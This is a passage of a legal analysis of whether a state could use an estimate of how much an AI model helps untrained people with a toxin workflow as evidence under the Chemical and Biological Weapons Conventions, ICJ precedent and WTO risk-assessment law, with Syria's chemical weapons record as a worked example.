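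Syria was the most obvious candidate for a challenge inspection. On 7 April 2018 a government helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on a residential building in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus, killing about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites they associated with chemical weapons. Greengarden argues in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that they should have requested an inspection instead. He quotes the disarmament expert Paul Walker, who asked why Washington, if it knew enough to choose targets, did not send inspectors to them.

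A request about one of the three targets, the Barzah research centre near Damascus, could have met every requirement of Part X. A request from State A that relied only on its uplift estimate could not:

| Requirement | Syria, April 2018 | State A, with only its estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Site | The Barzah research centre | None |
| Provisions concerned | The bans on developing, producing, stockpiling and using chemical weapons | The bans on developing, producing and stockpiling them |
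| Nature and circumstances | A chlorine attack, and the centre's suspected part in weapons research | A company's release of an AI model |
| Information behind the concern | The intelligence that led three governments to bomb the centre | A trial with untrained volunteers |

Barzah also shows what can go wrong. OPCW inspectors had already visited the centre twice in 2017 under a special decision of the Executive Council, and had found no scheduled chemicals or suspicious activity. Greengarden replies that the first visit took place more than five weeks after the OPCW had announced it to Syria, and that the inspectors did not see every area. A good request would have included these strong points. He argues less convincingly that the centre was highly likely to have stored some other chemical, such as chlorine, because drug makers use chlorine and Syria's attacks mostly involved it. Neither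 reason shows that there was chlorine at Barzah.

The three governments also had less need of Article IX because a 2013 decision of the Executive Council already allowed any member to name further sites in Syria for the OPCW to inspect. They therefore had another option in 2018 besides missiles and a challenge inspection, which makes Syria an imperfect test of whether the challenge procedure works.

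### How investigators express certainty

The treaty sets no standard of proof for a challenge inspection. The inspectors report facts, and the Council judges what they mean. A decision of substance normally needs a two-thirds majority of all Council members, so finding B in breach would take 28 votes, and fourteen members could prevent it by withholding theirs.

Investigations of alleged chemical weapons use follow separate rules, set out in Part XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex. The war in Syria led to several special investigations of alleged use, and the investigators had to decide how to state their degree of certainty.

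The Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the OPCW and the UN ran together from 2015 to 2017, rated its evidence against a party as overwhelming, substantial or sufficient. "Sufficient" meant credible and reliable enough to name that party as responsible. In August 2016 the mechanism reported on nine attacks and reached this level for three, attributing two to the Syrian air force and one to the Islamic State group. In October 2017 it used a term that was not on its scale, writing that it was "confident" that Syria had released the nerve agent sarin at the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed an extension of the mechanism's mandate soon afterwards.

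In June 2018, OPCW members replaced the earlier body with the Investigation and Identification Team. According to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the team examines cases in which the organisation has already found "use or likely use", as well as cases on which the earlier body issued no report. The team uses one threshold instead of three, and names a perpetrator when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the party was responsible, a phrase that other international inquiries also use. The threshold is met when reliable, consistent information would lead a reasonable person to accept the conclusion. This is a lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal court, and nobody has given it a percentage.

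A scale is more informative than a single threshold, because readers can tell a conclusion that barely passed from one that nobody could seriously dispute, but a threshold is easier to apply consistently. Under either system, investigators grade their evidence that a named party did something at a particular place and time, so even a flawless trial of novices could receive no grade in the case against B.

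OPCW members' response to the team's first report is the best guide to how much proof they require before they act. In April 2020 the team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine. In July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended several of its rights, including its vote. Members therefore treated reasonable grounds as enough for a penalty, though they had first given Syria the chance to avoid it.

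### The bombs that Syria had not declared

Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and declared a stockpile, which other states then destroyed. From 2014 onwards, the OPCW doubted that the declaration was complete. It raised 26 issues about gaps and inconsistencies, and by May 2026 it had resolved only seven. Syria had declared 26 locations connected to its programme, but the OPCW had information about more than 100 others.

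These doubts were well founded, but discrepancies in paperwork can have innocent explanations, particularly in a country at war. The evidence became much harder to explain away after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new authorities let the inspectors in. Samples from buried barrels contained a chemical warfare agent, and further samples contained a second one. In May 2026 a team found dozens of undeclared munitions, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents.

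Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that the munitions included rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. They also included bombs matching those dropped on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. By August the OPCW had verified the destruction of 42 bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026)).

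The finds showed that Syria's declaration had been incomplete. They also strengthened the Ltamenah findings, although a matching bomb in a store does not by itself identify who dropped another one nine years earlier. Russia's delegate objected that the OPCW was assigning blame too quickly. Syria's new government has an interest in blaming the old one, so reports in its state media need some caution. For example, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (Jeles, 2026), an article for the state news agency, cites a claim by Nidal Sheikhani, director of a centre that documents chemical attacks in Syria, that the papers identify who ordered the use of chemical weapons. Outsiders cannot yet check this claim, but inspectors can examine a bomb and laboratories abroad can test its contents.

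The inspectors had been working on Syria for twelve years, with far broader rights than a challenge inspection would give them, but they found these weapons only after the government changed. Even then, some evidence was lost when 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a location near Aleppo that had already been reported to the OPCW, and the army had to open an investigation. In July 2026 the organisation restored Syria's voting rights, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

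### State A goes to The Hague

Suppose A begins with a clarification request, claiming that B has a toxin weapons programme and attaching its uplift estimate. The estimate is admissible but no more relevant to this claim than it was in Geneva or New York. It is also insufficient for a finding, but A doesn't need one at this stage. The Council would forward a question supported by even less evidence, as it could Mauritania's. B would have 10 days to reply and could do so in one sentence, saying that it has no such programme and that A's volunteers have never worked for it.

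A would do better to ask about prevention, using the same questions about tests and safeguards that it could put to a consultative meeting under the BWC, to which the estimate is again relevant. The OPCW's procedure has an advantage over that meeting because the Council may call for a group of experts if B's answer is inadequate. These experts can come from outside the OPCW if its own staff lack the skills, so statisticians and AI evaluators could examine A's raw data in confidence and report on whether the rise from 5 to 15 percent is real. Even a report that supported A's estimate would not be enough for a finding against B, because it would concern the model and not what B's regulators had failed to do.

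If A instead requests a challenge inspection with only the estimate, it cannot complete the form without guessing a site. It could name B's best-known toxin research institute, and B might not find 31 Council members willing to stop the inspection within 12 hours. Inspectors would then spend three and a half days at an institute where the researchers work on vaccines. Afterwards, A would be unable to explain to the Council why it had chosen that site. The estimate would be admissible but neither relevant nor sufficient, and A could have to pay part of the inspection's cost.

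### Whether inspectors could visit a data centre

A's right to inspect covers "any facility or location" in B's territory or in any other place under B's jurisdiction or control, which includes a data centre there that runs the model. The model itself is a very large file of numbers rather than a location, and copies of it may be in several buildings at once, some of them in other countries. If the company has published the weights, as Reflection AI did with Beam, copies may also be on laptops in A.

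It is harder to say what the inspectors would look for. The AI model is not a prohibited object, because it is neither a toxic chemical nor a munition, and everyone already knows it exists. Air and wipe samples from a data centre would mostly contain traces of coolant and cleaning products. The useful evidence would be on the computers, either in records of what B's scientists had asked the model or in files used to train a private version on toxin production. But managed access expressly permits B to cover its computers and log them off. The Director-General must also choose the team from the OPCW's routine inspectors, who are trained in chemical plants and weapons.

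B would still have to make a reasonable effort to show that the covered machines had nothing to do with weapons. It might offer a list of customers or let one inspector watch a few searches of the logs. Neither would prove much, since B would control what the inspector saw. A can find out what the public model can do by using it. If A suspects that B's army has trained a secret model, the laboratory that would use the model's advice is a better place to inspect, because someone there has to handle the toxin.

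### An estimate alongside other facts

An uplift estimate could be of some use in a request that does not depend on it. Suppose A has purchase records showing that a front company delivered toxin production equipment to a small warehouse in B. The request would be well founded without the estimate, because A has a site, a suspicious event and information to support its concern.

A's trial weakens one objection B might raise, that the suspicion is absurd because the warehouse employs twelve people and none of them has ever worked in a laboratory. The trial measured what untrained people can do. If each attempt at the workflow succeeds 15 percent of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 percent.

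However, it was not very strong before the model existed. At 5 percent per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 40 percent. Both figures are probably too high, because repeated attempts are rarely independent. A would also need some reason to think that the staff had used the model. The estimate could also help A explain why it wants to inspect a small warehouse instead of a large factory, if A has tested people working with the kind of equipment that went there.

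In this supporting role, the estimate is admissible, and B's objection makes it relevant, but it is still insufficient. If the inspectors found the equipment in use, nobody would need the estimate, because the inspectors could see whether the staff knew how to make the toxin.

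## Duties to prevent, where the risk itself must be proved

In the second version of the test case, the prevention claim is that State B let a company release a model without adequate safeguards. One of the disputed facts is the size of the risk, and State A's uplift estimate is evidence about it.

Neither the BWC nor the CWC explains how to judge such a claim. The best guidance comes from the International Court of Justice, which has ruled several times on what a state must know and do when someone else may cause harm. None of the rulings discussed here concerned biological or chemical weapons, so A would have to argue by analogy.

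### What Article IV covers

Article IV, quoted in full in UNODA's *National Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention*, requires each state to take "any necessary measures" to stop people from developing, making, acquiring or keeping biological weapons "within the territory of such State, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere". UNODA adds that the necessary measures depend on each state's circumstances and legal system. B is therefore not in breach merely because its AI rules differ from A's.

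The reference to territory could be a bigger problem for A. If someone in B uses the model to make the toxin, Article IV plainly applies to B. If someone in A does so, the production happens on A's territory, and A's police have the first duty to stop it. A could reply that the company is under B's jurisdiction, but the company has produced only software.

Article IV also mentions only the activities that Article I bans. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, a review conference asked states to prevent every act that could contravene any provision of the treaty, including the ban on transfers in Article III. On that reading, B must stop its companies from doing what B itself may not do, such as helping another country to acquire weapons. This would let A avoid the problem of territory, although the conference's request did not amend the treaty.

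### Three accusations against Serbia

In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. Bosnia sued Serbia under the Genocide Convention, and the International Court of Justice (2007) had to decide several accusations about the same killings. Three of them required different proof:

| Accusation | What Bosnia had to prove | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Serbia committed genocide | Serbian state bodies, or people under their instructions or effective control, did the killing | Not proved |
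| Serbia was complicit | Serbia helped the killers while knowing that they intended genocide | Not proved |
| Serbia failed to prevent genocide | Serbia knew or should have known of a serious risk, and manifestly failed to use the means it had | Proved |

A could hope for a similar pattern. Its estimate is useless for proving that B has a weapons programme, but it may help prove that B ignored a serious risk.

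The standard of proof is only a little lower. The Court required "fully conclusive" evidence that Serbia had committed genocide, and for the failure to prevent it required "a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation". It put no percentage on either. (An arbitral tribunal used a third phrase in the *Trail Smelter* case of 1941, about fumes drifting from Canada into the United States, when it asked for "clear and convincing evidence" of serious injury.)

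The Court can be highly certain that a risk exists even when its probability is low. A would have to show very convincingly that B faced a serious danger, but the danger could be serious at a probability of 15 percent or far less. An estimate whose interval includes the possibility of no effect, like the pooled result of the Active Site trial, would not give the Court that certainty.

The evidence of what Serbia's leaders knew came mostly from conversations. On 14 July 1995 the European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, told President Slobodan Milošević of his serious concern and pressed him to let aid organisations reach the people of Srebrenica. The judges also took into account an American general's claim that Milošević said he had warned the Bosnian Serb commander against the massacre. Milošević denied saying this. The equivalent in the test case would be a letter from the company or another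 government telling B's regulators about the model before its release.

The Court calls the duty to prevent one of conduct, not of result. How much a state must do depends on its capacity to influence the people likely to do harm, which varies with distance, political ties and legal powers. Serbia had a great deal of influence over the Bosnian Serbs because it had armed and financed them. B has legal authority over the company but almost none over an unknown customer abroad. If the company has published the model's weights, B can no longer influence most of the people who use the model.

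Serbia could not defend itself by arguing that its efforts would have failed anyway, because the duty covered measures that "might have contributed" to preventing the genocide. To get compensation, Bosnia had to meet a much stricter test and show with sufficient certainty that Serbia's efforts would have averted the genocide. It could not, so the Court declared that Serbia had broken its duty but awarded no money for that breach.

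In the test case, the two tests could lead to different results. Suppose that better safeguards would have cut untrained people's success rate from 15 to 9 percent. They would have stopped 6 of every 15 people who succeed with the model as released, or 40 percent. B's failure to require them could be a breach, because they might well have helped. But if one person made the toxin and hurt someone, there is only a 40 percent chance that the safeguards would have stopped that person, so a claim for compensation would probably fail.

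The weight of A's trial also depends on who ran it. The Court is cautious about evidence that a party has prepared for the case and about material from a single source. It prefers records made at the time by people with direct knowledge, and pays particular attention to reliable statements that go against the interests of the speaker's own state. By these criteria, a trial that A commissioned for its complaint is worse evidence than a test that B's own safety institute ran before the release.

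### Whether someone must first make the toxin

Nobody in the test case has made anything yet. This could defeat A's claim completely, because the International Court of Justice also held that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide happens. The duty to act begins earlier, as soon as the state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. The Court took its rule on breach from the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, an influential statement of the general law, under which a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event occurs.

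A's best answer is that the two treaties are worded differently. Parties to the Genocide Convention undertook "to prevent" genocide, whereas BWC Article IV requires states to "take any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent the making or keeping of biological weapons. A state that has passed no law against making them has already failed to take a necessary measure, even if nobody on its territory has ever grown a dangerous germ. The Court said that duties to prevent vary with the wording of each treaty and that it was not laying down a rule for all of them.

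This argument is convincing for a criminal law, which almost everyone would agree is necessary. It is harder to apply to safeguards on an AI model, because A has to prove they were necessary with evidence about the size of the risk and the effect of the safeguards.

In the Bosnian case, Judge Ranjeva described prevention as an enduring duty of vigilance and cooperation that applies to every state party (*Separate opinion of Judge Ranjeva*, 2007). A could cite this, but a separate opinion carries much less authority than the judgment.

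A could also accuse B of skipping a required step instead of failing to prevent an event. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over mills on their shared river, the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had broken its duties to cooperate with Argentina while the mills were being planned, but had not broken its duties to protect the environment by authorising the larger mill. Uruguay was therefore responsible for failing to cooperate, even though Argentina had not proved the harm it feared. Similarly, if B had a duty to assess the model before release and did not, A could prove a breach even if no poisoning had occurred.

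### A night experiment in the Corfu Channel

A would rarely have direct proof of what B's regulators knew. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice (1949) explained how a state may prove another's knowledge indirectly, and relied on an experiment that partly resembles an uplift study.

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers, *Saumarez* and *Volage*, struck mines in Albanian waters, and sailors were killed. Three weeks later, British minesweepers found 22 moored mines in the same channel. Britain suggested that Albania had laid them, but offered no evidence. It then argued that Yugoslavia had laid them with Albania's connivance, and produced a witness who said he had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav ships. His testimony did not prove where the ships had taken the mines, and the Court wanted more certainty for such a grave charge.

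Britain succeeded with its last argument, that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them. The Court refused to infer this merely from the mines' presence in Albanian waters. But a state's control over its territory often prevents outsiders from obtaining direct proof of what happens there, so the Court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse" to inference and circumstantial evidence. The inferences still had to leave "no room for reasonable doubt".

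Experts appointed by the Court estimated that laying the mines would have taken at least two hours, with the minelayers passing about 500 metres from the shore. On the moonless night of 28 January 1949, they tested whether look-outs would have noticed, using a small, unlit motor ship that sailed past a monastery where Albania had said it kept a look-out post. The observers heard its engine from 1,800 metres, sighted the ship at 570 metres and could still see it at about 1,900. Albania had also been watching the channel so closely that it had fired on passing ships. The Court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines, and held it responsible for failing to warn the British.

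The night experiment, like an uplift study, measured what was possible under set conditions, not what anyone had done in 1946. It was persuasive because the experts used the actual look-out post and chose a ship that was hard to see, and because there was separate evidence that Albania had people watching.

A could build a similar case. Suppose B has a safety institute that tests models before release, and A's trial shows that any competent test of this model would have revealed a large uplift. B could then hardly claim that its institute had noticed nothing. A would have to test the version the company released, with the safeguards it had at the time, just as the experts went to the monastery. If B has no such institute, the trial can at most support the weaker claim that B should have known.

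A is also entitled to question B. According to the judgment, a state on whose territory an unlawful act has occurred may have to explain itself, and cannot simply reply that it knows nothing. A cannot insist on this rule in the test case because nobody has yet committed an unlawful act, but the questions it could put to B at a consultative meeting follow the same logic.

### How much care a risk demands

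In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice recognized every state's duty not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. The Court later based the duty to prevent environmental harm partly on that statement. In July 2025 it explained the environmental duty at length in an advisory opinion on climate change, requested by the UN General Assembly. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but they carry great weight.

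Under the opinion, the care that a state must take increases with both the probability and the severity of the possible harm. This is the clearest opening for an uplift estimate in any of these rulings. As a rough guide,

expected harm = people who attempt × share who succeed × harm per success

A's trial measures the second factor. If the other two stay the same, a rise from 5 to 15 percent triples the expected harm, but that harm could still be small. A one-in-ten chance of 100 deaths and a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths both have an expected toll of ten deaths. The Court gave no formula, and a government could reasonably treat the risk of 10,000 deaths as worse. Either way, A has to show how much harm one successful person could do with the toxin, which its trial does not measure.

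Several other parts of the opinion would help A:

- A state must actively seek the scientific information it needs to assess a risk, so B could not avoid the duty by never testing the model.
- New knowledge can raise the required standard of care, and so can technical standards that do not bind anyone.
- A state does not show due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", even when the science is uncertain.
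- A state must regulate private companies, and its failure to do so is its own conduct. A would not have to prove that the company acted for B.

The opinion also weakens B's possible reply that one more release changes little because the model raises success by a factor of only 1.25 over an earlier rival. The Court held that activities insignificant in isolation can cause significant harm together, and that states must assess their combined effect. B would therefore have to consider the series of models as well as the latest one.

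But the Court expects less from states with few resources, and it had far better science to rely on. It used the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which it called authoritative statements of the best available knowledge. Uplift research has no body of that standing, and its largest public laboratory trial had 153 participants. B could fairly argue that a regulator who read all the published studies would still not know how dangerous the model was.

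To get damages, a claimant has to show a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link. In the climate case, the Court split this into two questions: whether human activity caused a particular event or trend, which scientists can often answer, and whether one state's conduct caused a particular loss. The law professor Caroline Foster (2025) writes that the Court sketches a pathway for establishing causation. An uplift study could help A with the first question, by showing that such models help people make toxins, but not with the second.

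### What an assessment has to contain

The clearest duty A could accuse B of neglecting is to assess the risk before the release. In the climate opinion, the Court repeated its pulp mills holding that a state has not acted diligently if it skips an environmental impact assessment of an activity that may cause significant harm across a border. The Court treated this as one example of a more general duty to assess environmental risks. A would have to persuade other governments to extend that duty to weapons risks from software, which is a considerable step.

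Even then, the Court left the content of an assessment largely to each state's own law. A would have a fairly simple complaint if B required no assessment, but if B accepted a ten-person trial that compared the model only with a rival model, A would have to explain which rule made the trial inadequate.

A would also bear the burden of proof. Argentina had argued that the precautionary approach required Uruguay to prove that its mill was safe. The International Court of Justice (2010) accepted that precaution might be relevant to interpreting the treaty but did not reverse the burden. The two sides had also commissioned conflicting reports, and their experts addressed the judges as members of the legal teams. The Court would have preferred the experts to appear as witnesses, so that the other side and the judges could question them. This is another reason for A to let its researchers answer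 questions themselves.

### How trade law tests a risk estimate

World Trade Organization (WTO) judges apply a much more detailed test. Under the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, a country may restrict imports to protect health, but it must normally base the restriction on a risk assessment. If an exporting country complains, a panel examines the assessment, and the losing side can appeal to the Appellate Body.

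In *EC – Hormones* (1998), the United States and Canada challenged a European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The Appellate Body held that a risk assessment did not have to express the risk as a number or show a minimum level of danger. A government could rely on another organisation's assessment, or on the views of a respected minority of scientists. It could also consider how people behave outside the laboratory, including the chance that farmers would misuse the hormones.

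The Europeans lost anyway, because their evidence did not reasonably support the ban. Several studies showed a general risk of cancer from the hormones but did not examine residues in meat from treated cattle. One expert estimated that about one woman in a million would get breast cancer from eating such meat. The Appellate Body gave his estimate little weight because he had not based it on his own studies of those residues. The Europeans had also raised the danger that the hormones would be misused, without properly assessing it.

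In *Australia – Salmon* (1998), Canada challenged an Australian ban on uncooked salmon, which was meant to keep out fish diseases. The rule for diseases is stricter than the rule for substances in food, because the assessment has to evaluate how likely the harm is and not just whether it could happen. The Appellate Body required three steps:

1. Identify the diseases to keep out, and the damage they could do.
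2. Evaluate how likely each disease is to enter, establish itself or spread, and the consequences if it does.
3. Evaluate that likelihood again for each protective measure that the government might adopt.

Australia had completed the first step. Its report contained some evaluation of likelihood, but the Appellate Body held that this was not enough and that Australia had not properly compared the available measures.

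A's estimate would do well on some of these requirements and badly on others:

| Requirement | What an uplift study would need | What A has |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the specific risk (*Hormones*) | The released model, the toxin workflow and realistic users | Success rates of untrained people on that workflow |
| Actual conditions of use (*Hormones*) | Users who have to find materials and get round safeguards | Unknown, unless A publishes its method |
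| Likelihood and consequences of harm (*Salmon*) | Estimates of how many people would try, and what they could do with the toxin | Nothing |
| Likelihood under each possible measure (*Salmon*) | Success rates with different safeguards | Nothing |

The missing comparison of safeguards matters most, because A says that B should have required better ones. A would need to compare at least three groups: one without AI, one with the model as released, and one with the model behind the proposed safeguards. If their success rates were 5, 15 and 9 percent, A could show that the safeguards remove 6 of the 10 percentage points added by the model, which would be much more useful than showing only that the model tripled the success rate.

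It would also be expensive to obtain. Detecting a fall from 15 to 9 percent takes about 456 people per group, by the same approximation that gives 137 per group for detecting a rise from 5 to 15 percent. A could save money by testing the safeguards separately, for example by measuring how often skilled testers get past them, but would then have to estimate what the result meant for novices.

A study that passed the WTO's test would still not prove A's case. The test is whether a government has good enough evidence to justify its own caution. The agreement does not oblige any government to be cautious, so a country that admits every kind of beef does not break it. If A banned the model at home, it could use the trial to justify the ban, roughly as a country that bans salmon uses a risk assessment, although the agreement does not cover software. But A wants to use the trial to prove that B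 broke the law by being less cautious, and that should take more evidence.

### Whether releasing a model is assistance

A might instead accuse B of assisting weapons makers in breach of BWC Article III. UNODA summarises that article as a duty not to assist "anyone" to acquire biological weapons, but the treaty's text is narrower. It bans transfers to "any recipient whatsoever", while its ban on assistance covers only states, groups of states and international organisations. Review conferences have declared that the article also covers recipients below the level of the state. The CWC bans assistance to "anyone", so that treaty would be a better basis for a complaint about assistance to lone individuals.

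In either case, A would have to find an act by B. The company released the model, and a private company's conduct does not become its government's merely because the government allowed it. A would have a better argument if B had paid for the model, owned the company or ordered the release.

The harder question is whether B could assist someone without knowing it. Neither ban mentions knowledge, and both forbid assisting "in any way", which A could read as covering accidental help. But "assist" appears alongside "encourage" and "induce", which are difficult to do by accident. If accidental help were enough, a state that sold fermenters or trained foreign microbiologists would break the treaty whenever one customer or student turned out to be a weapons maker. States would then risk a breach by honouring their undertaking in BWC Article X to exchange equipment and information for peaceful purposes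 as fully as possible.

The Srebrenica judgment supports the narrower reading. Serbia gave the Bosnian Serbs what the International Court of Justice called "quite substantial" political, military and financial aid, and they carried out the massacre partly with those resources. The Court still did not find Serbia complicit, because Bosnia had not conclusively shown that Serbia's authorities knew of the decision to kill the men, which the perpetrators made only shortly before they acted. The general rule on one state's aid to another also requires the aiding state to know the circumstances of the wrongful act.

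An uplift estimate cannot supply that knowledge, because a regulator who reads that 15 percent of untrained people can complete the workflow learns about a risk but not about anyone's plans. Releasing a general-purpose model is therefore very unlikely to count as assistance by itself. The case would be different if B learned that a particular foreign laboratory was using the model to make a weapon and ordered the company to keep the laboratory's account open. A would then need to produce the order and the evidence about the laboratory, and the uplift estimate would only help to show that the assistance was useful.

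### Why B might reject these standards

B's simplest objection is that nobody can apply these standards to it. Bosnia could sue because the Genocide Convention sends disputes to the Court. The BWC has no such provision, and the CWC allows referral to the Court only if both sides agree. B could add that the Court limited its 2007 ruling to genocide, and that the climate opinion is about the environment.

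All of that is true, but governments at a consultative meeting still need a way to judge a complaint under Article IV, and the treaty gives them none. The Court's tests are the best developed available, and they are more consistent across subjects than B suggests. In both the climate opinion and the Bosnian case, a state is responsible if it failed to take measures within its power, but not merely because it failed to achieve the desired result. The General Assembly could also ask the Court for an opinion on what Article IV requires, as it did on climate change. Such an opinion would explain the duty without deciding whether B had broken it.

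B could also attack the estimate, since the published trials are small and uncertain. How much this matters depends on what A says B should have done. A would need strong evidence to show that B should have blocked the release, because that would have placed a heavy burden on the company and its lawful users. A would need much less evidence to show that B should have asked the company for its test results, and a weak study could be enough, because asking is almost no burden.

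The most serious objection is that states never agreed to this duty. Merriam notes in a law review article on bioterrorism that the rules on biological weapons focused for decades on what states themselves develop, possess and use. The BWC's negotiators did not discuss whether a government should test software before a company sells it. UNIDIR divides BWC compliance into legally binding, politically binding and wholly voluntary layers, and B could argue that testing AI models belongs at most to the voluntary one. Many governments with their own AI companies would probably agree with B, because they would have to meet the same standard.

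A could answer that the negotiators deliberately chose open wording. "Any necessary measures" would mean little if it covered only the measures that seemed necessary in 1972. States have had to regulate DNA synthesis and other technologies that did not exist when they joined, and the Court treats due diligence as a standard that changes with new knowledge.

A is right that Article IV can apply to AI models, but that does not mean the article already requires a particular trial, baseline or maximum risk ratio. States have not agreed on any of these, so A will have to negotiate a rule that specific if it wants one. B could not have known in advance that A would choose a threefold rise as the limit.

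### State A's case against B's regulators

A's estimate is admissible for the claim under Article IV, as it is in all the procedures under the two treaties. It is relevant to how serious the risk was and, depending on the date of the trial, possibly to what B knew. If the company ran the trial before the release and sent B the results, they are good evidence of B's knowledge. If A ran it six months after the release, it can show that the risk existed, but B could not have read the results in time.

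The estimate is not sufficient, because A would also have to show that B had warning, could have required a safeguard that might have helped, and manifestly failed to act. If other governments adopt the Court's rule from the Bosnian case, A would also have to show that someone made or acquired the toxin. For the assistance claim, the estimate is admissible but only marginally relevant and far from sufficient, because it contains nothing about whom B helped or what B knew about them.

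A can make the estimate more useful by sending it to B. Once B has received a credible study with its full method, it can no longer claim that it did not know about the risk. If the company runs the model on its own computers, B can still require better safeguards, and what B does after receiving the study becomes evidence in any later dispute. If the company has already published the weights, the study arrives too late for B to contain this model, but B will know about the risk before the next model is released.
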